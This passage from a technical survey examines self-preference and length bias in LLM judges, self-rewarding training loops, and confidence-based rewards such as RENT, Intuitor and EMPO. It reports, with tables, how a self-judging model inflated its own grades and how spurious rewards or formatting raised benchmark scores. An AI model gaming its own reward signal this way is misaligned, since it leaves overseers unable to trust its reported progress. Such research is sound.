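This is a large correction to the claim that judges favour themselves, but the error that Roytburg and colleagues subtract still matters for training. A judge that gives nearly half its vote to a wrong answer will mislabel many preference pairs, whoever wrote the answer. In self-judging, this error is a larger problem than the self-preference that remains after the correction.

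Studies of open-ended tasks need another way to hold quality constant. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to score answers to 100 requests and kept pairs whose scores differed by no more than 0.25 points out of 10. They measured how often each judge chose its own answer in both orders of presentation, then subtracted how often it chose a designated answer when neither was its own. Of 20 models, eight favoured their own answers, nine disfavoured them and three were close to neutral. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer 74.1% of the time, against a baseline of 43.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own 19.3% of the time, against a baseline of 42.2%.

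Yang and colleagues intend the baseline to remove general preferences for style and length, but it corrects for inconsistency instead. Each answer in an outside pair takes a turn as the designated one, so the baseline equals half the rate at which the judge picks the same winner in both orders. A judge that favours long answers and also writes them would still be measured as favouring itself.

*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve judges with human annotators on 2,205 pairs of mostly open-ended answers in seven languages. In nine of twelve combinations of a judge with its own or a related model, the judge favoured that model's answers by 5.2 to 11.0 points. Judges did not always favour models from the same developer. GPT-4o-mini favoured its own answers by 10.0 points but disfavoured those of an older GPT-4 by 7.0. Self-preference is common, but its size and even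 its direction depend on the model and the method of measurement.

### Recognition, familiarity and length

One explanation is that a judge recognises its own writing. Pombal and colleagues asked nine judges whether they had written each answer. On the programming problems, the self-preference ratio was 1.88 for the judges' own answers that they recognised and 0.72 for those they didn't. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that changing the stated author shifted the scores of identical text.

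Other results fit this account less well. Roytburg and colleagues reran the news-summary experiments that Panickssery and colleagues had used in 2024 to link self-preference to self-recognition. With the control in place, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 gave their own inferior summaries a share of the vote 18 to 23 points lower than other models' inferior summaries. When Ansari and colleagues labelled each medical answer with its author's name, average self-preference fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places, so most of the effect must come from something in the answers.

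Judges may favour text from their own model family partly because its wording is familiar. Perplexity measures how improbable a text's tokens are, on average, under a given model, so low perplexity means that the wording is close to what the model would have written. In the experiment by Awuni and colleagues, judges gave each token of same-family text about twice the probability they gave to tokens from other families. Adding this difference to the statistical model cut the estimated same-family effect by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116 in log-odds. The researchers present this as an association, since whatever makes a text probable may also make it appealing for other reasons.

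Pombal and colleagues found that familiarity explained less of the self-preference. Among the quarter of answers with the lowest perplexity, where the judge's own texts and outside texts were similarly familiar to it, the self-preference ratio was still 1.48 for programming and 1.03 for the medical benchmark. One study compared whole answers in pairs, while the other checked single criteria. Comparing whole answers is a vaguer task, which may leave more room for wording to influence the verdict.

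The evidence on length is more consistent. In the multilingual study, judges chose the longer answer in 64.9% of comparisons and humans in 60.2%. On overall quality, the gap between judges and humans was close to zero when the two answers' lengths were within 25% of each other, and 9.1 points when one answer was at least twice as long. In the medical study, Ansari and colleagues found that doubling an answer's length was associated with a ranking 1.31 places better, after controlling for which model wrote it. Longer answers can be more complete, so not all of this preference is bias, but the gap between judges and humans suggests some of it is.

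It is less clear whether length causes self-preference. On programming problems, Pombal and colleagues found that the self-preference ratio rose from 0.90 for the shortest quarter of a judge's own answers to 5.32 for the longest. But on single medical questions, Ansari and colleagues found less self-preference for answers longer than the model's usual ones. This difference hardly matters for self-judging, because a bias towards longer answers distorts the ranking with or without self-preference.

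### Which biases cancel out

Suppose a judge's score for candidate $i$ has the form

$$s_i = q_i + b + c\,\ell_i + \varepsilon_i$$

where $q_i$ is quality, $b$ is a fixed bonus for the judge's own text, $\ell_i$ is length, $c$ is the weight the judge gives to length, and $\varepsilon_i$ is noise. If the same model wrote every candidate, they all receive $b$. The difference between two scores is

$$s_i - s_k = (q_i-q_k) + c(\ell_i-\ell_k) + (\varepsilon_i-\varepsilon_k)$$

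and the bonus has gone. DPO uses only the order of the two answers, so $b$ has no effect on its pairs. In GRPO, $b$ disappears with the group's average reward. The preference for length remains in both.

The main measurements of self-preference are therefore a poor guide to self-judging. GPT-5.6 Sol ranks its own answer almost three places too high by the panel's standard, but this does not show how well it would rank eight of its own answers. Measurements of biases that vary among one model's answers are much rarer. The medical length estimate comes close, because it accounts for the author. A preference for a confident tone would also remain after the subtraction, and Moonshot deliberately put such a preference into the score by instructing Kimi K2's critic to penalise hedging.

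The cancellation can fail when the scale has a ceiling. In the bridge example, summaries A and B averaged 4.33 out of 5, and C, which had the wrong date, averaged 4.00. Adding half a point to each average leaves the gap unchanged, but adding a full point to every grade, capped at 5, raises all three averages to 5.00 and removes the judge's only indication that C was worse. A bonus also matters if the method keeps every answer above a fixed score, or mixes in answers from people or other models. If the bonus depends on the judge recognising its own answers, it isn't constant, because the judge may recognise some and miss others.

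### Familiar wording and entropy minimisation

A preference for low-perplexity text does vary among the candidates, and it pushes training in the same direction as a confidence reward. The penalised objective behind DPO shows how far the resemblance goes. Its best solution multiplies each answer's probability under the reference model by $\exp(r/\beta)$. Let the reward be $q + \lambda \log \pi_t(y\mid x)$, where $\pi_t$ is the current model, which also serves as the reference, and $\lambda$ is the weight the judge gives to familiarity. The next model is then

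$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x) \propto \pi_t(y\mid x)^{\,1+\lambda/\beta}\, e^{\,q(y)/\beta}$$

The second factor favours better answers. The first sharpens the distribution by raising the existing probabilities to a power greater than one. If $\lambda$ is a tenth of $\beta$, an answer that was twice as likely as an equally good rival becomes 2.14 times as likely after one round and about six times as likely after ten, although the judge never rated its content higher.

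*Why Self-Rewarding Works* analyses the extreme case, in which the reward is based only on probability and has no separate quality term. Written grades are far from that extreme. Awuni and colleagues estimate that an answer with a likelihood advantage of one standard deviation has about 15% higher odds of winning a comparison. Their estimate comes from text by several model families, and answers from a single model probably differ less in likelihood. A judge can also reject a fluent answer for a wrong date, which a reward based only on probability cannot do. Self-judging therefore includes a weak form of entropy minimisation, whose effect can build up over rounds.

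### Choosing the best and worst of 64

Selection can make a moderate bias the main thing a model learns from a preference pair. Suppose a model writes 64 answers to one request, and the judge's highest- and lowest-scoring answers form the pair. Assume that score, quality and length are jointly normal, each measured in standard deviations from its mean. The highest of the 64 scores is on average 2.34 standard deviations above the mean and the lowest is equally far below, so the two scores differ by about 4.7 standard deviations on average.

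Under joint normality, the expected quality of an answer with score $s$ is $\rho s$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between score and quality. The expected quality gap between the two answers is therefore $4.7\rho$, and the same rule gives the length gap:

| Property | Correlation with score | Expected gap | Chance that the chosen answer has more of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 0.3 | 1.4 | about 85% |
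| Length | 0.5 | 2.3 | about 97% |

The chosen answer is better in most preference pairs and longer in nearly all of them. Length is also a much easier pattern for a model to learn, so training on these pairs reinforces length more strongly than quality.

Sampling more answers doesn't correct the imbalance. With four candidates, the number Yuan and colleagues used, the expected gaps are 0.6 for quality and 1.0 for length. Sampling 64 candidates instead widens both gaps but leaves their ratio at 3 to 5. Changing that ratio requires changing the correlations, through a more accurate judge or a rule that limits differences in length.

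The correlations here are illustrative, and real grades are discrete, with many ties. Some of the correlation with length may be legitimate, since human annotators chose longer answers 60.2% of the time. But a positive correlation with length is consistent with the self-rewarding experiment, in which answers more than doubled in length.

### What happens inside the loop

When a model trains on its own verdicts, its scores can rise for reasons other than better answers. The Meta-Rewarding judge, for example, learned to give higher grades. Outside judges also rated the later answers more highly, so the answers did improve somewhat, but the inflation made the judge's own grades useless for measuring progress.

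*Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) describes a related problem, in which the chosen and rejected answers become more alike from round to round. The gradient of the DPO loss for one pair is

$$-\beta\,\sigma\big(-\beta[\Delta(y_w)-\Delta(y_l)]\big)\,\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

The factor with $\sigma$ lies between 0 and 1 and scales the update. The final bracket sets the update's direction, towards making the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. As the model's internal representations of the two answers converge, the bracket shrinks towards zero and learning stops.

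When the gradient vanishes, the model may still be making mistakes that its judge penalises only lightly, and training no longer corrects them. After enough rounds of preferring specific summaries to vague ones, the model stops producing vague ones. The remaining candidates differ in details such as the wrong date, for which the judge in the bridge example deducted a third of a point.

Near-ties cause another difficulty, because DPO requires a winner even when the judge has no good basis for choosing one. Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *CREAM*, call this overconfident preference labelling. They compare the rankings from successive versions of the model. If two versions rank a pair of answers differently, the preference is probably noise and should count for less in training.

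The experiments use Llama-2 and Llama-3 models of about 7 billion parameters. At this size, training on written grades lowered performance in the first round, so the main experiments use the reward implied by DPO: $\log\pi_t(y\mid x)-\log\pi_0(y\mid x)$. An answer scores well if training has made it more probable than it was in the initial model. CREAM (consistency regularised self-rewarding) samples five answers per prompt and ranks them twice, first with the current model's reward and then with the previous model's.

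Five answers make ten pairs. If the two rankings agree on eight pairs and disagree on two, their Kendall correlation is $\tau = (8-2)/10 = 0.6$. CREAM converts this to a consistency rate, $C = (\tau+1)/2 = 0.8$, and trains on a mixture of the pair and its reverse:

$$C\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y_w \succ y_l) + (1-C)\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y_l \succ y_w)$$

At the start of a round, the two parts partly cancel, leaving $2C-1$ of the usual update, or 60% in this example. At $C = 0.5$ they cancel completely. The method averages $C$ over all prompts, so within a round a clear preference and a near-tie have the same weight.

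Wang and colleagues tested the result on four sets of multiple-choice questions and on GSM8K, all of which have checkable answers. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

| Training | Llama-3, round 1 | Llama-3, round 2 | Llama-2, round 1 | Llama-2, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain self-rewarding | 80.99 | 80.71 | 48.00 | 40.08 |
| Fixed value of $C$ | 80.89 | 81.29 | 48.22 | 49.95 |
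| CREAM | 81.72 | 83.37 | 48.83 | 50.51 |
| External reward model | 83.09 | 82.12 | 58.86 | 59.35 |

Before these rounds, Llama-3 scored 80.24% and Llama-2 49.35%, so plain self-rewarding barely improved Llama-3 and lowered Llama-2's score by more than nine points. DPO had raised the reward of the chosen answers relative to the rejected ones, as designed, while the model became worse at the tasks. The fault lay in the labels, since Llama-2 gained ten points when an external reward model with access to the correct answers ranked the same kind of candidates.

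A fixed value of $C$ was enough to prevent Llama-2's loss, and the model ended the second round slightly above its starting score. Most of the protection therefore came from trusting the labels less. Measuring consistency added about half a point for Llama-2 and two points for Llama-3. Finding the fixed value required a search over several settings, which is hard to do without labelled examples to test them on.

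Plain self-rewarding gave noisy judgments. Successive Llama-3 models agreed on fewer than half of all pairs, with consistency $C$ at 0.39 and then 0.46. In the first comparison, they picked the same best and worst answers for 3% of prompts, below the 5% expected from random picks among five candidates. With CREAM, $C$ was 0.73 and then 0.92, and the models picked the same best and worst answers for 59% of prompts in the later comparison.

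Agreement between versions of a model is evidence that their rankings aren't noise, but it can't reveal a bias that every version shares. If every version ranks longer answers higher, their rankings will agree, $C$ will be high, and CREAM will train on that preference at almost full strength. CREAM's successive models share biases that an independent judge might not have, because each is trained from the one before.

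### Can training or reasoning correct the judge?

The main reply to these concerns is that judging can improve along with answering, so a bias in the first judge need not grow with each round. In the self-rewarding experiments, agreement with human rankings rose by three points over the two rounds of self-judging. CREAM's models also ranked answers more accurately than plain self-rewarding ones, both on a general test of reward models and on their own task answers, although their accuracy never exceeded 70%.

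*Why Self-Rewarding Works* takes a different approach and changes the form of the label. Its training target is the difference between two answers' rewards instead of a verdict that one answer wins, so two nearly equal answers have a target close to zero. This avoids the overconfident labels that CREAM softens, but it does not change the reward itself, so any preference for familiar or long text remains.

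So far, having judges reason more carefully has not reliably reduced their biases. Pombal and colleagues varied how much GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reasoned before checking instructions, and found that more reasoning slightly improved accuracy but did not reduce self-preference. Roytburg and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning helped some judges and made others worse, and that Qwen models often favoured themselves more when they used it.

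A judge's written explanation can also make a bad verdict look sound. Mikhailov and colleagues asked human readers to infer a judge's preference from its explanation alone. When the verdict contradicted the human label, readers still identified the judge's choice from 87% of the explanations and the human choice from only 2%.

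## Entropy minimisation: how confidence becomes a reward

Entropy minimisation needs no written verdict, because the model's next-token probabilities show how confident it is. In spring 2025, five research groups published methods that reward this confidence. These methods all depend on a capable model being right more often when it is confident. Almost all the evidence for them comes from mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, where a program can check the answers.

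### Three measures of confidence

Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*, estimate entropy in two ways, both based on $N$ answers $y^1,\dots,y^N$ sampled for a prompt $x$. Token-level entropy measures the spread of the whole next-token distribution at every step and adds up the results:

$$\hat H_{\mathrm{tok}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{|y^i|} H\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y^i_{<t})\big),\qquad H(p) = -\sum_{v\in\mathcal V} p(v)\log p(v)$$

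Here $\mathcal V$ is the vocabulary. Trajectory-level entropy uses only the probabilities of the tokens that the model actually drew:

$$\hat H_{\mathrm{traj}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\pi_\theta(y^i\mid x) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{|y^i|}\log\pi_\theta(y^i_t\mid x,y^i_{<t})$$

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, use a third measure, self-certainty. It compares each next-token distribution with a uniform distribution $U$, which gives every token the same probability, and averages the divergence over the answer:

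$$\mathrm{SC}(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(U\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big) = -\frac{1}{|y|\,|\mathcal V|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\sum_{v\in\mathcal V}\log\big(|\mathcal V|\,\pi_\theta(v\mid x,y_{<t})\big)$$

A confident model has low entropy and high self-certainty. The table gives each measure in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms, for a single step with a hypothetical vocabulary of three tokens.

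| Measure | Probabilities 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | Probabilities 0.97, 0.02, 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Token-level entropy | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| Trajectory-level estimate if the model draws the likeliest token | 0.36 | 0.03 |
| Trajectory-level estimate if it draws the least likely token | 2.30 | 4.61 |
| Self-certainty | 0.32 | 1.75 |

For the less confident distribution, the entropy is $-(0.7\ln 0.7 + 0.2\ln 0.2 + 0.1\ln 0.1) = 0.80$ and the self-certainty is $-\tfrac13(\ln 2.1 + \ln 0.6 + \ln 0.3) = 0.32$. Averaged over many draws, the trajectory-level estimate matches the entropy, at 0.80 for this distribution and 0.15 for the more confident one, but a single draw can be far from the average.

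Self-certainty gives every token the same weight, however unlikely it is. Changing the second distribution to 0.97, 0.0299 and 0.0001 lowers its entropy only from 0.15 to 0.14, but raises its self-certainty from 1.75 to 3.15. Qwen2.5 models have about 150,000 tokens in their vocabulary, nearly all of them implausible at any step. Self-certainty therefore depends largely on how close to zero the probabilities of those tokens are.

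### Sums, averages and answer length

Entropy is never negative, so if the reward is minus the summed entropy of the tokens, an extra token can never raise the reward. Suppose one answer has 50 tokens with an average entropy of 0.30, and another has 200 tokens with an average of 0.15. Summing gives rewards of −15 and −30, so the short answer scores higher even though the model was less sure of its tokens on average. Averaging gives −0.30 and −0.15, so the long answer scores higher.

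Averaging removes the automatic penalty on length but rewards padding. If the 50-token answer then restates the question in 100 predictable tokens, each with an entropy of 0.02, its average falls to 0.11 and it scores better than the 200-token answer.

Zhao and colleagues saw both effects when they used log-probability as the reward. Rewarding the total log-probability of an answer quickly shortened the answers of a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters. Rewarding the average log-probability per token lengthened the answers of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and accuracy fell in both cases.

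### EM-FT, EM-RL and EM-INF

Agarwal and colleagues use entropy in three ways. EM-FT uses it as the loss in ordinary fine-tuning. The model samples one answer per prompt, and gradient descent lowers the token-level entropy at each step of that answer. EM-RL uses reinforcement learning with four rollouts per prompt, and its only reward is negative entropy. One version, EM-RL-token, uses token-level entropy, and the other, EM-RL-sequence, uses the log-probability of the whole answer. Both rewards are summed over the tokens, which biases them toward short answers.

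These methods follow different parts of the same gradient. If $p_t$ is the next-token distribution at step $t$, the entropy of the model's answers changes with its parameters as

$$\nabla_\theta H = \mathbb E\Big[\sum_t \nabla_\theta H(p_t)\Big] + \mathbb E\Big[\Big(\sum_t H(p_t)\Big)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\Big]$$

EM-FT lowers entropy through the left-hand term, by sharpening the model's distribution at every point in a sampled answer. EM-RL-token works through the right-hand term, by making answers more probable if they pass through points where the distribution is already sharp. On a word problem, EM-FT raises the model's confidence in each step of the method it has picked, while EM-RL-token makes it more likely to pick methods with predictable steps. The log-probability reward in EM-RL-sequence covers both terms on average.

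Agarwal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 35,000 mathematics prompts and tested it on five sets of problems with checkable answers. The table shows average accuracy in per cent. RLOO, a method similar to GRPO, compares each rollout's reward with the average reward of the others in its group.

| Training | Uses correct answers | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 24.9 |
| EM-FT | No | 40.2 |
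| Majority voting | No | 40.7 |
| EM-RL-sequence | No | 41.6 |
| EM-RL-token | No | 42.9 |
| GRPO | Yes | 42.1 |
| RLOO | Yes | 43.9 |

On this model, rewarding confidence worked about as well as rewarding correct answers. The same was true in programming, where EM-RL-token raised the average score of a different 7-billion-parameter model from 22.3% to 27.0%, and RLOO raised it to 27.5%. The researchers stopped every reinforcement learning run early based on its results on a validation set. If that set had answers, as is normal, the confidence methods had some indirect help from labels.

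Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained far less from the same set-up. On MATH problems, EM-RL-token raised its accuracy from 40.6% to 41.0%, while RLOO with correct answers reached 52.0%. Across all five sets, the average rose from 19.6% to 19.9% with EM-RL-token and to 25.6% with RLOO. On Minerva, one of the five, all three versions of entropy minimisation lowered the score by at least three points. The model could evidently still improve, but its confidence was a poor training signal. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that Llama lacked some of the reasoning habits that Qwen had. They also found that entropy minimisation had almost no effect on a test of personal values.

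EM-INF involves no training. For each token of an answer, it runs 5 to 15 steps of gradient descent on the logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities, to lower the entropy. It stops at a minimum entropy, usually between 0.1 and 0.5, because going further would amount to greedy decoding. The most likely token stays the same, so the method changes the output only when the model samples.

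Lowering the sampling temperature has a similar effect. Halving it turns the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 into about 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02. A change in temperature preserves the order of the tokens, whereas EM-INF can reorder those below the top one, but this gave EM-INF no consistent advantage. On mathematics, EM-INF raised the average score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct from 44.2% to 46.4%, while an automatic temperature adjustment raised it to 45.3%. The temperature adjustment did better for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

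EM-INF's most striking result was on SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, where it raised Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's score on the main problems from 4.6% to 10.7%, above GPT-4o's 9.2%. But SciCode's test set has only 65 main problems, so the model solved just four more than before.

### RENT: average entropy as the reward

*Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces RENT, a method that rewards low entropy averaged over the tokens of an answer. RENT uses this reward in GRPO, with five rollouts per prompt. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, average accuracy over five mathematics and science benchmarks rose from 50.2% to 57.7%, with the largest gain on AIME 2024, from 11.0% to 27.0%.

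Prabhudesai and colleagues trained and tested on the same questions for four of the five benchmarks, as Zuo and colleagues did in TTRL. They didn't give the model the answers, so this is a fair test of adapting to a known set of questions, but it doesn't show that the model would do better on new ones. For the fifth benchmark, GSM8K, they used separate training and test questions. Mistral-7B improved from 38.1% to 49.2% on it, while the other five models gained between 0.2 and 1.1 points. Most of these five already scored above 85%, which left little room for improvement.

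Prabhudesai and colleagues also found that confidence near the end of a response correlated with accuracy much better than confidence near the beginning. But confidence in the tokens of the final answer was a poor guide to accuracy, perhaps because the model is by then copying a result that its reasoning has already reached.

### Intuitor: self-certainty as the reward

Zhao and colleagues use self-certainty as the reward in a method called Intuitor. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 problems from MATH, with seven rollouts per problem, and tested it on other questions. The table compares Intuitor with GRPO, which used the correct answers. LiveCodeBench is a programming benchmark, and AlpacaEval, with scores adjusted for length, is the only open-ended test.

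| Model | GSM8K | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 | 3.7 |
| GRPO with correct answers | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 | 6.9 |
| Intuitor | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 7.1 |

Intuitor came close to GRPO in mathematics and beat it at programming, although neither method trained the model on programming. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to a reward that covers all the reasoning instead of only the final answer. The programming gain depended heavily on the KL penalty, which keeps the model close to its starting point. With a coefficient of 0.005, LiveCodeBench accuracy was 15.3%, but without the penalty it fell to 8.1%, below that of the untrained model.

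Intuitor also worked outside the Qwen family. On MATH-500, it raised Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct from 43.6% to 47.6% and OLMo-2-7B, a model with publicly available training data, from 30.2% to 37.2%. GRPO reached 49.4% and 37.4%, respectively. Both models had already learned to follow instructions. Intuitor did not improve the near-zero accuracy of the base version of Llama-3.2-3B, which had not been trained to follow them.

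The method was sensitive to its set-up in other ways. With larger Qwen models, the original set-up failed from the start because the models solved the given problem and then went on to an unrelated one. Zhao and colleagues got training to work by simplifying the system prompt, lowering the learning rate and sampling sixteen answers per problem.

### One question and ten steps

*One-shot Entropy Minimization* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains a model on a single question. Like EM-FT, the method lowers token-level entropy directly, but it averages over the answer's tokens and stops after ten updates. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average score on six mathematics, logic and programming benchmarks rose from 29.2% to 51.1%. Training on a much larger set of questions gave only 43.0%.

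The question asks for the wind speed that puts a given pressure on a sail. Gao and colleagues chose it because the model's answers to it varied most between right and wrong. They needed an answer key to pick the question, though not to train on it. The key's answer of 12.8 miles per hour is slightly off, since the formula in the question gives 12.7.

Selection also raises the headline score. Across 16 random seeds with identical settings, average mathematics scores differed by up to a factor of two. Gao and colleagues report peak performance, and they favoured a sampling temperature of 0.5 because scores varied more there and reached higher peaks. A user without labelled test questions would not know which of the 16 models to keep.

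Other models benefited less. Llama-3.1-8B's average rose from 32.0% to 33.1%, although its MATH-500 score fell by more than six points. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 50.3% to 49.8%, and a model already trained by reinforcement learning with correct answers fell from 49.3% to 44.5%.

### EMPO: entropy over meanings

A model can be unsure of its wording and sure of its answer. "The total is 42" and "So we get 42" differ in their tokens but not in their result, and token-level entropy counts that difference as uncertainty. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Right Question is Already Half the Answer*, avoid this with EMPO, short for entropy minimised policy optimisation. It samples $G$ answers and groups those with the same meaning into clusters. If cluster $c_j$ contains $|c_j|$ answers, its estimated probability and the entropy over meanings, called semantic entropy, are

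$$p(c_j\mid x)\approx\frac{|c_j|}{G},\qquad H = -\sum_j p(c_j\mid x)\log p(c_j\mid x)$$

Each answer's reward is the probability of its cluster. In the earlier example, five of eight attempts gave 42 and the other three all differed. The semantic entropy is therefore 1.07 nats, and each 42 gets a reward of 0.625 while each other answer gets 0.125. GRPO computes the same advantages from these rewards as it did from the majority-vote rewards.

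The two methods differ when the minority answers form clusters of different sizes. If eight answers split four, three and one, majority voting gives each of the four +1 and the rest −1. EMPO gives answers in the three clusters +0.77, −0.26 and −2.32 respectively, so it penalises the second-largest cluster only slightly and the single answer heavily. It also skips questions with very high entropy, because the model's answers to them are unreliable, and those with very low entropy, because further training on them would risk overconfidence.

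For mathematics, Zhang and colleagues cluster the answers with text-matching rules. For other questions, a separate model with 1.5 billion parameters checks whether two final answers imply each other, without using the reasoning that led to them. EMPO can therefore handle answers that are worded differently, but it still needs a short final answer to compare, which a summary or a story doesn't have.

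EMPO raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on five mathematics benchmarks from 30.7% to 48.1%. GRPO, which used correct answers in training, reached 46.8%. Zhang and colleagues report a rise from 33.7% to 51.6% in the version published at NeurIPS. They also used EMPO to train the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B on questions from physics, economics and other subjects. Its score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many fields, rose from 32.1% to 50.1%, while GRPO reached 54.5%.

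### Prompts and answer formats

Some of these gains come from low starting scores. With training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH problems rose from 43.8% to 70.8% in the evaluation by Agarwal and colleagues, from 53.0% to 78.8% in the one by Gao and colleagues, and from 64.8% to 78.0% in the one by Zhang and colleagues. The scores differ much less after training than before, so a method can appear twice as effective because of how its inventors tested the untrained model.

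Chandak, Goel and Prabhu found this problem in most of the seven popular papers on reinforcement learning that they examined in 2025, three of which used confidence rewards. The scores reported before training were well below those in official releases or standardised evaluations, and in several cases the trained model scored lower than a properly tested untrained one. They argue that better prompts, sampling settings and answer extraction could have achieved the same gains without training. Their comparison relies on published figures, and a better evaluation might have raised the trained models' scores too.

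Prompting alone can have large effects. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that a meaningless prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 19.4 points over the default prompt. In the MMLU-Pro experiment, giving the untrained model five worked examples raised its score from 32.1% to 46.8%, a gain of 14.7 points, compared with 18.0 from EMPO. Intuitor raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's score on GSM8K from 0.2% to 71.1%, but the untrained model had been answering chat-style prompts with repetitive nonsense, so most of that gain must have come from learning to produce a usable answer.

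Prabhudesai and colleagues tested this explanation directly by training models with a reward for correct formatting alone. They also tried random rewards and their rivals' methods on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with these results in per cent:

| Reward | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AMC | AIME 2024 | GPQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 90.6 | 76.2 | 42.3 | 11.0 | 31.1 | 50.2 |
| Format only | 91.3 | 77.4 | 45.8 | 15.6 | 33.8 | 52.8 |
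| Random | 91.0 | 77.4 | 45.9 | 15.6 | 34.2 | 52.8 |
| Self-certainty (Intuitor) | 92.9 | 78.3 | 52.5 | 20.0 | 33.7 | 55.5 |
| Majority voting (TTRL) | 93.3 | 82.2 | 52.1 | 17.2 | 34.6 | 55.9 |
| Average entropy (RENT) | 91.1 | 82.3 | 51.8 | 27.0 | 36.5 | 57.7 |

Formatting accounts for about a third of RENT's gain, and the remaining five points are evidence that rewarding confidence helps beyond formatting. The evidence is weaker on GSM8K, the only benchmark with separate test questions, where the format reward did slightly better than RENT for three of the six models. RENT's lead over majority voting comes entirely from AIME, which has only 30 questions. The two methods are practically tied on the other four benchmarks.

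### Why random rewards can help

The random reward in this table, assigned by coin toss, had almost the same effect as the format reward. Random rewards helped much more in *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), which trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with various rewards and tested it on MATH-500. Rewarding correct answers raised the model's score by 29.1 points, rewarding incorrect answers by 24.1, random rewards by 21.4 and a format reward by 13.8. Llama and OLMo models did not show the same large gains from random rewards.

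EM-RL-token's 27.0-point gain on MATH problems came from the same Qwen model. The experiments differ in other respects, so their scores aren't directly comparable. But without a random-reward control, the gain cannot be attributed to the confidence signal alone.

A reward set by a coin toss contains no information about the answer, so its updates should cancel out on average. *Spurious Rewards* attributes the gains to a bias in GRPO, whose limit on the size of each update restricts unlikely tokens more than likely ones. With a typical setting, the algorithm stops reinforcing a token once its probability reaches 1.2 times its previous value. A token at 0.1 reaches that limit at 0.12, but a token at 0.9 never reaches it, because probabilities can't exceed 1. Training can therefore favour what the model was already likely to write, as entropy minimisation does.

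One such habit of Qwen2.5-Math is to write solutions like Python programs without running any code, and these solutions tend to be more accurate. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* reports that their share rose from about 65% to over 90% under spurious rewards. Any training that reinforces this habit will raise the score, whether or not its reward identifies good answers.

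Researchers disagree about how much of this is due to GRPO. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues reproduced the bias in a toy problem with two equally good actions. GRPO drifted towards the action that was more likely at the start, while REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm, did not. But *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes that the limit explains the gains in accuracy. The paper treats low entropy as a way to stabilise training, but warns that low entropy can lock in poor solutions and so is no substitute for a real reward.

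Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found that the starting model matters even when the training data are identical. They trained two versions of OLMo-2, saved at different points in its development, on the same answers to arithmetic problems with the same random rewards. When the answers came from the earlier version, it gained an average of 0.6 points over 16 runs, while the later version gained 4.5. In its best run, the later version rose from 13.5% to 80.0%, but the earlier one never passed 9.5%. Random rewards therefore seem to bring out abilities that a model already has, though unreliably, since the best run was far above the average.

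Confidence rewards also seem to rely on abilities the model already has. Zhang and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with versions of it trained by EMPO and by GRPO. The trained versions were more likely to find a correct answer in a few attempts at a problem, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the original model caught up and sometimes overtook them. Training had made existing solutions easier to find, even when GRPO used correct answers.

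But random rewards do not always help. When Zhao and colleagues used them on Qwen2.5-3B with chat-style prompts, the model became much worse, whereas Intuitor improved it. This result and the RENT comparison are the best evidence that confidence itself is a useful signal. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage or Method?*, connect these conflicting results to how well the model already fits the task.

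### Did the models memorise the test questions?

A model may also be confident because it has seen the question before. If its pretraining data included the benchmark problems and their solutions, lowering its entropy could simply make it recite them more reliably. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews evidence that this is a concern for Qwen. Given only part of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. This might explain why confidence was a much better guide for Qwen.

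The strongest reply to the memorisation objection comes from *One-shot Entropy Minimization for Language Model Reasoning* (ICML 2026), a later version of the one-question experiment. The researchers pretrained a 7-billion-parameter model from scratch on data from which they had removed the test material. Entropy minimisation with one question and about ten updates still produced substantial gains in mathematics, logic and programming. Memorised test questions therefore cannot be the whole explanation, although they may have inflated the Qwen results.

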